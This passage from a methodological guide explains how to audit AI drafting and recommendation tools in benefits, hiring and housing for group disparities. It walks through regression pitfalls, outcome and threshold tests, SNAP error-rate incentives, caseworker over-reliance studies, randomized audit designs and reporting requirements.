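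Many auditors keep the probabilities instead of assigning everyone to one group. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff but not the problem with neighborhoods. A better check is to ask a random sample of claimants for their race, with a promise that caseworkers won't see the answers, and compare the results with the estimates. Surnames and addresses can't identify a disability, so the auditor needs self-reports or linked records for that.

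### Raw selection rates

The simplest analysis compares how often each group succeeds, which is the right starting point for a claim of disparate impact.

Gaebler and colleagues first calculated raw selection rates from GPT-3.5's ratings of the real Texas applicants. When they counted only the top rating of 5 as a pass, women passed more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants. When a 4 also counted, White applicants passed most often, and men and women passed at nearly equal rates. With a pass mark of 3, all the groups passed at similar rates. The estimates were imprecise, and differences in qualifications could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers then ran their name-swap test.

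Readers can draw mistaken conclusions from raw selection rates, as a comparison from Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, shows. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Eightfold employees, compared the company's own product, Match Score, with nine general-purpose models. The researchers used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, removed names and other personal details, and counted a score at or above each model's median as a selection. Match Score came out ahead, with a lowest impact ratio for any racial group of 0.957, compared with 0.640 to 0.809 for the other models.

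They conclude that the language models have "inherent bias", but their method can't establish that because it doesn't adjust for qualifications, and they acknowledge that different groups may apply for different kinds of jobs. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 also compares only the lowest and highest rates among seven racial groups, 59.3 percent for Native American candidates and 76.6 percent for Asian candidates. Its rates for Black and White candidates were 65.9 and 68.5 percent, a ratio of 0.96.

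Match Score was also somewhat better at predicting candidates' success, which the researchers defined as getting an on-site interview, an offer or the job. If recruiters saw Match Scores when they chose whom to interview, that definition would favor the product. An employer should treat the study as a vendor's claim and ask for a comparison on its own applicants, run by someone without a stake in the result.

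### Adjusting for eligibility

Auditors usually use regression to separate bias from differences in the cases. They estimate how the chance of approval depends on the claimant's group after accounting for facts such as earnings, length of service and the reason for leaving. If women are still approved less often than men with the same recorded facts, sex may have affected the decisions.

Omitted-variable bias occurs when the data lack a fact that influenced the decision and is more common in one group. Suppose a tool approves 80 percent of claimants who have a doctor's letter and 40 percent of those who don't, regardless of sex. Three-quarters of the men and half of the women have a letter. The tool then approves 70 percent of men and 60 percent of women. If the agency's database has no field for doctors' letters, a regression will show a 10-point penalty for women that the tool did not apply.

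Controlling for every available variable can hide real discrimination, a problem called included-variable bias. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black workers and had little to do with the job. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have compared only workers with the same schooling and missed much of the harm. Controls can also hide intentional discrimination. When lenders practiced redlining, refusing mortgages in minority neighborhoods, a regression that controlled for neighborhood would have shown no discrimination.

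Auditors of drafting tools can easily make the mistake of controlling for the tool's own findings, because those findings appear in the draft. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women give equally good testimony, but the tool describes 800 of the men and only 600 of the women as credible. It then approves 70 percent of the people it calls credible and 20 percent of the rest, which makes 600 approvals for men and 500 for women. If the auditor controls for credibility, the gap disappears, because the tool discriminated when it judged credibility and then approved men and women with the same credibility finding at the same rate.

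The auditor should control only for facts that existed before the tool read the file, not for the tool's own summary, credibility findings or reasons. Those earlier facts can also reflect bias. A manager who disciplines women more readily will leave more warnings in their personnel files, and controlling for warnings assumes that men and women deserved them equally. It helps to publish the result with and without each doubtful variable.

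Jung and colleagues propose controlling for one number instead of dozens of facts. For a benefits tool, the auditor would first use re-reviewed cases to estimate each claimant's chance of being entitled, μ, from all the recorded facts, including race and sex. The second step compares claimants from different groups who have the same chance:

$$\log \frac{P(D = 1 \mid A = a, \mu)}{P(D = 0 \mid A = a, \mu)} = \theta_a + g(\mu)$$

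D is 1 for approval, A is the claimant's group, and g is a curve that lets approval become more likely as the chance of entitlement rises. θ measures how much a group's odds of approval differ from the comparison group's at the same chance of entitlement. The last step is to calculate how strong an unrecorded fact would need to be to overturn the result.

The researchers applied the method to 2.2 million police stops in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 percent of the White pedestrians they stopped, 57 percent of the Black pedestrians and 58 percent of the Hispanic pedestrians. The odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for White pedestrians. When the researchers controlled for everything the officers had recorded, the figure fell to about 1.2. Controlling only for the estimated chance of carrying a weapon produced substantially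 larger disparities. The White pedestrians who were stopped were more likely to be armed, at an estimated 2.7 percent compared with 1.5 percent for Black pedestrians.

However, this is a test of disparate impact, as Jung and colleagues make clear. They simulated frisk decisions that depended on the recorded circumstances but not directly on race. Their method still found that the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians, because the simulated officers relied on circumstances that were poor guides to who had a weapon. The ordinary regression correctly found almost no difference in treatment. An auditor investigating disparate treatment should therefore run both analyses and follow up any gap with name swaps on the same kinds of files.

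### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at what happens after the decision. If the Black borrowers a bank approves repay more often than the White borrowers it approves, the bank may be accepting only exceptionally safe Black applicants. For benefits, the auditor would compare what share of approved claimants in each group turn out to be entitled. A higher share suggests that the group faced a stricter standard.

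This outcome test is appealing because it doesn't require a list of every fact that influenced the decision, but it can find a double standard where none exists. Suppose a tool approves anyone whose chance of being eligible is at least 50 percent. Half the applicants in each group have a 40 percent chance. The other half have a 95 percent chance in group A and a 60 percent chance in group B. The tool approves the stronger half of each group. On re-review, 95 percent of the approved applicants in group A prove eligible, compared with 60 percent in group B. The outcome test wrongly suggests that the tool set a lower bar for group B.

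The test fails here because it compares the average approved applicant in each group, while a double standard affects applicants near the threshold. Statisticians call this infra-marginality. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analyzed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test's results misleading in practice. Their alternative, the threshold test, simultaneously estimates each group's distribution of risk and the standard applied to that group. Jung and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the threshold test, caution that its results depend partly on the statistical model's assumptions and that using it takes considerable expertise.

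Error rates can also differ between groups when the tool applies the same standard to everyone. In an example with 1,000 applicants in each group, 675 people in group A and 500 in group B are eligible. The tool denies 200 eligible people in each group, which is about 30 percent of those eligible in group A and 40 percent in group B. This gap is still a good reason to act, because eligible people in group B lose benefits more often, and the agency may be able to help them by collecting better evidence before it decides.

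Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose combining the outcome test with raw approval rates. Their test indicates discrimination only if a group has a lower approval rate and its approved members also succeed more often. In the example, the tool approves half of each group, so the combined test correctly shows no evidence of a double standard.

They prove that when both signs point the same way, the conclusion is correct under one condition. As the chance of success rises, a given group's share of the people at that level must either keep rising or keep falling. This condition approximately held in data on loan defaults, bar exams, reoffending and police searches. When they applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies, they found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

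The condition can fail when one group is easier to assess than the other. If the share of strong applicants in the earlier example is changed to 30 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B, group A has both the lower approval rate (30 percent) and the higher success rate (95 percent). The combined test then indicates discrimination against group A, even though the tool still applies the same 50 percent threshold to everyone.

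This could easily happen in a benefits office. If group A mostly has regular payroll records and group B mostly does casual work, the tool's predictions can be nearly certain for group A's strong cases but never quite as certain for group B's. None of the four fields that Gaebler and Goel checked involved benefits, so an auditor should use re-reviewed cases to test the condition before relying on the result.

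With a language model, an auditor can examine cases near the approval threshold directly by running each file many times, selecting the files that the tool approves about half the time, and having experts decide them. If the experts find 70 percent of these borderline claimants in group B entitled but only 50 percent in group A, group B needs a stronger case to get approved. For an appeals tool, this would be a better outcome test than comparing all the claimants it approves. It wouldn't show whether the tool reacts to the protected attribute or misjudges the kind of evidence that group B tends to have.

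### A housing audit with 471 clients

Few published audits compare a language model's output with what happened to real people in social services. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) does so with records on 471 clients of a nonprofit that helps homeless people on the street. Outreach workers had seen each client at least monthly from 2019 to 2021. The models had to predict the best housing each client would reach by 2021: none, a temporary place such as a hospital, a shelter or transitional housing, or permanent supportive housing.

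Each prompt listed facts such as age range, race, gender and earlier housing, and some versions also included a model-written summary of the workers' casenotes. The researchers tested two Llama models with no training on the task, and tested the larger one again after training it further (fine-tuning) on records of past clients. They compared these with a random forest, a conventional prediction method, which they gave only the listed facts.

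With four possible outcomes, a single approval rate wouldn't do. For each outcome c and group g, the researchers measured how far the group's true-positive rate was from the rate for all clients:

$$d(c, g) = |TPR_c(g) - TPR_c|$$

They reported the average and largest of these gaps. They also reported the average and largest gaps between groups in the share that the model predicted would reach each outcome. The table gives the true-positive gaps in percentage points, first without the summaries and then with them.

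| Model | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 17B, no training on the task | 33.1% → 47.0% | 2.8 → 4.4 | 8.8 → 12.5 |
| Llama 70B, no training on the task | 23.2% → 30.8% | 1.2 → 3.9 | 11.2 → 10.9 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 70.2% → 68.6% | 7.1 → 2.1 | 20.9 → 9.7 |
| Random forest, no summaries | 61.2% | 7.1 | 17.4 |

Lee and colleagues' conclusion that summaries can be used "safely" is too strong. They emphasize the fine-tuned model, whose gaps shrank when it received the summaries while its accuracy barely changed. The other two models became more accurate with summaries, but their average gaps grew.

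The test set was also small. It contained 15 percent of the clients, or about 71 people, so the fine-tuned model's drop in accuracy amounts to about one person. The researchers report no confidence intervals, but the 95 percent interval around an accuracy of 70 percent is roughly 11 points either way. The full dataset had about four men for every woman. If the test set had the same mix, it included about 14 women spread over four outcomes, and one different prediction could change the women's true-positive rate for an outcome by 25 points or more. When the researchers told the fine-tuned model to pay attention to earlier housing as well as the summaries, the largest gap rose from 9.7 to 47.0 points, but a few people could account for that increase.

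More data wouldn't fix the answers used to score the models, because those answers recorded where people ended up, which depended on landlords, vacancies and past discrimination as well as need. If a woman needed supportive housing and never got it, a prediction that she would stay on the street counted as correct. An agency that used such predictions to allocate housing could repeat the old pattern while scoring well on accuracy and equal true-positive rates. The agency would need experts to judge what each client needed, using the evidence available at the time.

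Lee and colleagues acknowledge the history of unequal access to housing and limit their findings to short, heavily redacted notes. Their method of running the same clients with and without summaries is worth repeating with a much larger sample because it shows what the text adds to the listed facts.

### Why SNAP's payment error rate can improve while eligible people lose benefits

States have a strong reason to judge AI tools for SNAP by the payment error rate, because it will soon determine what share of benefit costs they pay. Under H.R. 1, the 2025 federal tax and spending law, states with a rate of 6 percent or more will have to cover 5 to 15 percent of those costs, in most cases from October 2027. The national rate fell from 10.93 percent in fiscal year 2024 to 10.62 percent in 2025 (USDA, 2026).

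The rate covers only households that received benefits, so it leaves out families that the state wrongly turned away. As FRAC (2026) pointed out, a state that denied every application would have an error rate of zero. Reviewers add overpayments, underpayments and payments to ineligible households, without letting them cancel out. In FRAC's example, a state issues $10 million, pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays others by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000, so its error rate is 6 percent.

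In a more realistic example, a state could lower its error rate by denying people whose cases are hard to calculate. Suppose 1,000 eligible households should each receive $200 a month, and 100 of them have earnings that change from week to week. The state gets the payment wrong by $100 for all 100 of those households and for 90 of the other 900. Half the errors are too high and half too low, so the state still issues $200,000 in total. Its errors add up to $19,000, or 9.5 percent. If it wrongly denies all 100 households with changing earnings, it issues $180,000 with $9,000 in errors, and its rate falls to 5 percent. The state avoids the new charge, but 100 eligible households lose their food benefits. If most of those households belong to one racial group, that group bears most of the harm.

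*Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) notes that states currently pay no penalty for improper denials. States must still measure them through the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), which covers households that a state denied, suspended or cut off. Utah's payment error rate in fiscal year 2024 was 5.74 percent, under the threshold (USDA, 2025). But its CAPER was 67.15 percent, compared with 43.81 percent nationally (USDA, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, 2025).

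The CAPER counts late or unclear notices and other procedural faults as well as wrong decisions, so Utah's rate doesn't mean that it wrongly denied two-thirds of these households. FRAC reads a rate above 50 percent as meaning that a state wrongly turned away more than half of eligible people, but the rate includes other kinds of error and isn't a share of eligible people. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives a national rate of 44.5 percent for fiscal year 2023, with the decision itself inaccurate in 17 percent of cases.

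Even the 17 percent leaves out some eligible people. FRAC explains that if an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the required interview, the state can deny the application for the missed interview and record the denial as proper. FRAC also blames wrongful denials and new obstacles for large falls in participation, including a 50 percent drop in Arizona between January 2025 and February 2026. Both may well have contributed, but H.R. 1 also extended work requirements to millions more people, so some of those who left no longer qualified.

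An audit of a SNAP tool should measure wrongful denials by group and count eligible people who lost benefits over a missed interview or document. Michigan has reported the payment errors its tool identified, which is a different measure. Nevada says its SAS software has caused no wrongful denials or delays, as Blake reports. To check that claim, reviewers would have to reopen a random sample of the cases that the software flagged and the state then denied, along with some where benefits stopped because the household didn't answer a request for more documents.

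## Test the caseworker and the draft together, then act

Caseworkers can turn equal drafts into unequal decisions. Suppose a tool recommends approval for 600 of 1,000 women and 600 of 1,000 men. In the women's cases, caseworkers change 60 approvals to denials and 20 denials to approvals. In the men's cases, they change 20 approvals to denials and 60 denials to approvals. They override 8 percent of drafts in each group but approve 560 women and 640 men.

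Caseworkers can also correct unequal drafts, so the gap in the drafts may be larger or smaller than the gap in the decisions. Let D be the draft's recommendation and F the final decision, with 1 for approval. For group a, let h be the share of recommended approvals that caseworkers overturn and k the share of recommended denials that they overturn. Then

$$P(F=1 \mid A=a) = P(D=1 \mid A=a)(1-h_a) + P(D=0 \mid A=a)\,k_a$$

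In the example, h is 10 percent for women and 3.3 percent for men, while k is 5 percent for women and 15 percent for men. An audit that reported only the overall override rate would miss these differences.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to an automated process does not by itself improve outcomes. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some had advice from a model that used gender and nationality, and others had advice from a model that ignored both.

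The researchers had told the professionals that relying on the discriminatory model could lead them to discriminate, but the professionals followed it as often as the fair model. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, and they overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. They earned more if they chose applicants who performed well, and the discriminatory model was more accurate, so some may have had a financial reason to follow it.

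Caseworkers might also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which researchers call selective adherence. *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) did not find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants. The study took place shortly after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for childcare benefits, and the paper suggests that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that its own staff would behave the same way, now or in five years.

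### What to log for each case

| What to log | What to compare between groups | How the comparison can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Draft recommendation | Approval rate before review | The groups' cases may differ |
| Final decision | Approval rate after review | The gap may come from the drafts, the caseworkers or both |
| Overrides, by direction | Share of approvals overturned and share of denials overturned | One group may receive worse drafts, which caseworkers are right to overturn |
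| Edits | Facts added or removed, and expressions of doubt added or removed | Changing one word can matter more than rewriting a page |
| Review time | Median minutes for the same type of case | A short review can be careful, and a long one can be an interruption |
| Caseworker | Each person's override rates | One person may handle few cases from a group |

The agency can include overridden and accepted drafts in its expert re-review to find out whether overrides improve decisions. People differ in how well they override. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct before trial.

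### How wrong suggestions affect caseworkers

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who advise clients and help them apply for SNAP but don't decide claims. They built a benchmark of 770 difficult multiple-choice questions based on common errors in SNAP cases, and two experts confirmed each answer. The experiment used 89 of these questions, and each caseworker answered 45.

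Of the 125 caseworkers, 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and a control group of 31 saw none. The researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong.

| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped on average, but wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate. For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a correct suggestion and a plausible wrong one. Caseworkers answered 38 percent of these correctly without help, 73 percent with a correct suggestion and about 20 percent with a wrong one. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion reduced their accuracy by about two-thirds.

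The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). They took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, so review time wouldn't have revealed how much they relied on the chatbot. They also ignored many correct suggestions. On hard questions, they got only 65 percent right even when every suggestion was correct, so simply telling staff to distrust a tool could harm claimants too.

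The experiment measured accuracy, not disparities between groups. Changing the hypothetical client's age or gender had no significant effect on accuracy, but the researchers didn't vary race or test what happens when wrong suggestions are more common for one group.

Suppose a tool is right in 90 percent of one group's cases and 80 percent of another's, and caseworkers respond to it as they did on those 35 questions. A rough estimate from those results is that the caseworkers would get 68 percent of the first group's cases right and 62 percent of the second's, so about half of the tool's 10-point gap would remain after their review.

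### Recruiters' choices and biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, directly tested how much people rely on racially biased recommendations. They analyzed 1,526 screening decisions for 16 occupations, made by 528 participants recruited online. Each decision involved five male candidates. Four had similar qualifications, of whom two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified one had to choose two White candidates and one non-White candidate, or the reverse.

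The table shows how often participants chose more White candidates.

| Candidates the simulated AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| One White and one non-White | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly non-White | 25% | 23% |
| Only White | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White | 9% | 14% |

The participants largely reproduced the AI's preference, whichever group it favored. Some did so even though they rated the recommendations as poor quality, so an agency can't rely on reviewers' own accounts of how much the tool influences them.

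The design probably exaggerates how often people would follow a biased tool in ordinary hiring. Most participants were not experienced recruiters, and they had little reason to reject a recommendation because the four qualified candidates were about equally good. But a biased draft is also most likely to change the result when the decision is close.

An implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise common in bias training, seemed to reduce stereotyped choices by about 13 percent when people took it first. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result justifies further testing but not relying on the exercise as a safeguard.

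### Colorado's trial with unemployment adjudicators

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial run with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment. The tool drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers, not rulings. Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims from people who had quit. The researchers randomly assigned each adjudicator to start with or without the tool, then switched them every week. Two adjudicators handled each claim with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts after one adjudicator left early.

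All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per draft, which was not statistically significant. Quality reviewers, who didn't know which drafts had involved the tool, found no improvement on average. But they preferred two adjudicators' drafts when those adjudicators had the tool, which suggests it may help some people catch up with their colleagues.

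The adjudicators used 22 percent of the tool's drafts unchanged and discarded 1 percent. Reviewers preferred the edited versions to the originals, and Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance. The edits are good evidence that adjudicators improved the drafts, but not that they would notice a disparity, because the researchers didn't plant errors to see how many the adjudicators would catch, and each adjudicator saw only one version of a claim.

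The researchers balanced their sample by race, ethnicity, gender and language but reported no results for those groups. Their design would still be a good starting point for an audit. During the trial, adjudicators working without the tool wrote questionnaires that reviewers preferred to the agency's originals by 56 to 26 percent. Without this control group, the researchers would have had only past work to compare with the tool's results, and they could have credited the tool with an improvement that came from the adjudicators or the conditions of the trial.

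### Cross the claimant's identity with the draft

An auditor can find out how much of a disparity comes from the draft by randomizing both the name on the file and whether the caseworker sees a draft. Real caseworkers decide past files, including many borderline ones, in about the time they normally have. No caseworker sees the same file twice. For each file shown with a draft, the auditor picks the draft at random from the tool's runs, because a hand-picked one could be unusually good or bad.

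This kind of test has a precedent in criminal justice. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) randomized whether a risk assessment was available for pretrial release decisions. Providing the assessment appeared to widen an existing difference between men and women but had little effect on racial differences. Magesh and colleagues note that the experiment involved only one judge.

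Suppose an agency runs such a test and gets these approval rates:

| | Man's name | Woman's name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 55% | 52% | 3 points |
| Draft shown | 59% | 50% | 9 points |

Without a draft, the caseworkers already approve men more often by 3 points. The draft adds the difference between the two gaps:

$$(59 - 50) - (55 - 52) = 6 \text{ points}$$

An auditor who tested only the condition in the second row would attribute all 9 points to the tool. The 6 points added when caseworkers use the tool could have two sources. The tool may write worse drafts for women, or caseworkers may trust the same draft less when it concerns a woman. To separate them, the auditor can add a third condition in which both names come with the same draft, apart from the name and pronouns. If the gap there is 4 points, 3 of the 9 points come from the caseworkers' own disparity, 1 from how they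 use an identical draft, and 5 from differences between the drafts.

This test needs many decisions. With 1,000 in each of the four cells, and assuming the decisions are independent, the 95 percent interval around the 6 points runs from about −0.2 to 12.2. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6-point effect, the test needs about 8,600 decisions in total, roughly 11 times as many as Colorado's trial produced. Comparing results on the same files can reduce that number, but few agencies could spare the staff.

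A smaller agency can estimate the draft's effect on final decisions by combining two tests. Suppose a large name-swap test finds a 4-point gap in recommendations. In a small experiment, caseworkers then decide borderline files with drafts randomly assigned to recommend approval or denial. If they approve 75 percent of files when the draft recommends approval and 35 percent when it recommends denial, the recommendation shifts their approval rate by 40 points. The expected gap in final decisions is 4 × 0.40, or 1.6 points. With 200 decisions for each kind of draft, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 40-point shift runs from about 31 to 49 points. This estimate assumes that caseworkers respond to drafts in the same way for both groups, and it covers only the effect of the recommendation, not the draft's wording.

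Either test should include some drafts with a planted error, such as a missing medical fact, so the auditor can compare how often caseworkers catch it for each group. Transcripts can't reproduce a referee's memory of a hearing, so this part of the test may understate how often Nevada's referees would catch errors.

### Tell a detected disparity from a bounded null

Before seeing the results, the agency should set the criteria for three possible conclusions. It has detected a disparity if the 95 percent interval excludes zero after any correction for multiple comparisons. It has a bounded null if the gap passes the equivalence test. If neither is true, the result is inconclusive.

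With a margin of 1 point, a gap of 4 points (95 percent interval 0.8 to 7.2) is a detected disparity. A gap of 0.1 (90 percent interval −0.6 to 0.8) is a bounded null. A gap of 1.5 (95 percent interval −1 to 4) is inconclusive, and calling it "no evidence of bias" would hide the chance of a serious problem.

A very large audit can detect a gap that is within the margin, such as 0.5 points with an interval from 0.2 to 0.8. The agency should report both findings and, if it can, fix the cause, because the margin doesn't make it lawful to deny someone over their name.

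| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Recommendations favor one group | Stop showing recommendations. Keep the tool for fact extraction only if it has passed a separate test for omissions |
| Summaries omit more for one group | Stop using the summaries until a changed prompt or model passes a new test |
| Drafts are equal but overrides are not | Require a second reviewer when a caseworker changes an approval to a denial, and investigate the pattern |
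| Drafts change with the name but no group loses on average | Check whether the changes recur under other names from the same groups, and send unstable cases to a second reviewer |
| Bounded null | Continue, keep logging, and set a date for the next audit |
| Inconclusive | Collect more data before expanding use, and have a second reviewer check close denials if the interval includes a harmful gap |

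Second reviewers should decide from the record before they see the draft or the first caseworker's decision. Otherwise the same draft could mislead both the caseworker and the reviewer.

The agency needs to test **a new prompt or model** on files it didn't use to make the choice. Suppose ten prompts all have a true gap of 3 points, and the agency measures each gap on 400 files with a standard error of 1.65 points. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be only about half a point on average. The agency could then adopt that prompt as a fix, although it is no better than the others.

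**Reopening past cases** is necessary when a flawed version has already affected real decisions. Suppose it handled 2,000 women's appeals and recommended approval 4 percentage points less often than it would have for the same appeals under men's names. On balance, about 80 more women received a recommended denial. The average doesn't show which women they were, and caseworkers may have corrected some of the drafts.

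The agency can rerun the denied files many times under several names from each group. Experts should first take the cases where a man's name most improves the chance of approval and decide them again from the full record. They should also sample the other denials, because a slanted summary can influence a caseworker without changing the recommendation.

### When to repeat the audit

An audit applies to the system and staff that the auditor tested. A full or partial repeat is needed after any of these changes:

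- The supplier updates the model, or the agency changes the prompt, the retrieval system or the transcription software.
- The law changes, or the agency starts using the tool for a new type of case.
- The agency hires many new caseworkers or changes how long they have for a review.
- Override rates move outside a range fixed in advance, or complaints suggest a pattern.
- The date set at the last audit arrives, even if nothing else seems to have changed.

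An agency could set the range for the override rate at three standard errors on either side of the normal rate. If caseworkers normally override 8 percent of 500 drafts a month, the range is about 4.4 to 11.6 percent. A rate of 3 percent could mean that the drafts have improved or that caseworkers have stopped reading them, so it should prompt a re-review.

Staff can change how they use a tool even when the software stays the same. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles. Use tended to decline over time without continued support from the caseworkers' organizations. Magesh and colleagues recommend introducing AI tools gradually and evaluating them continuously, instead of making a single decision to deploy or not.

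### What the audit report must disclose

A reader should be able to tell what the auditor tested and how large a disparity the test could have missed. The report should therefore include:

- the model version, settings, prompt and test dates, with a description of any part the agency has to keep confidential
- where the files came from, how many were borderline, and which names and other cues the auditor varied
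- the number of runs, the noise floor, the rate of unusable drafts and the result of any planted control
- every planned comparison, with its gap and interval, including the inconclusive ones
- the margin, who set it, and how many people a gap of that size would affect each year
- override rates by group and direction, and whether the audit tested real caseworkers
- who paid for the audit, what the agency changed afterwards, and whether it reopened past cases

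Agencies may have to combine figures for small groups to protect people's privacy, but they should say which figures they combined. A useful published result could be this short: "Across 9,000 appeals, the tool recommended approval 0.3 percentage points less often under women's names than under men's. The 90 percent interval ran from 0.3 points in women's favor to 0.9 points against them, within our 1-point margin. We did not test how referees used the drafts."
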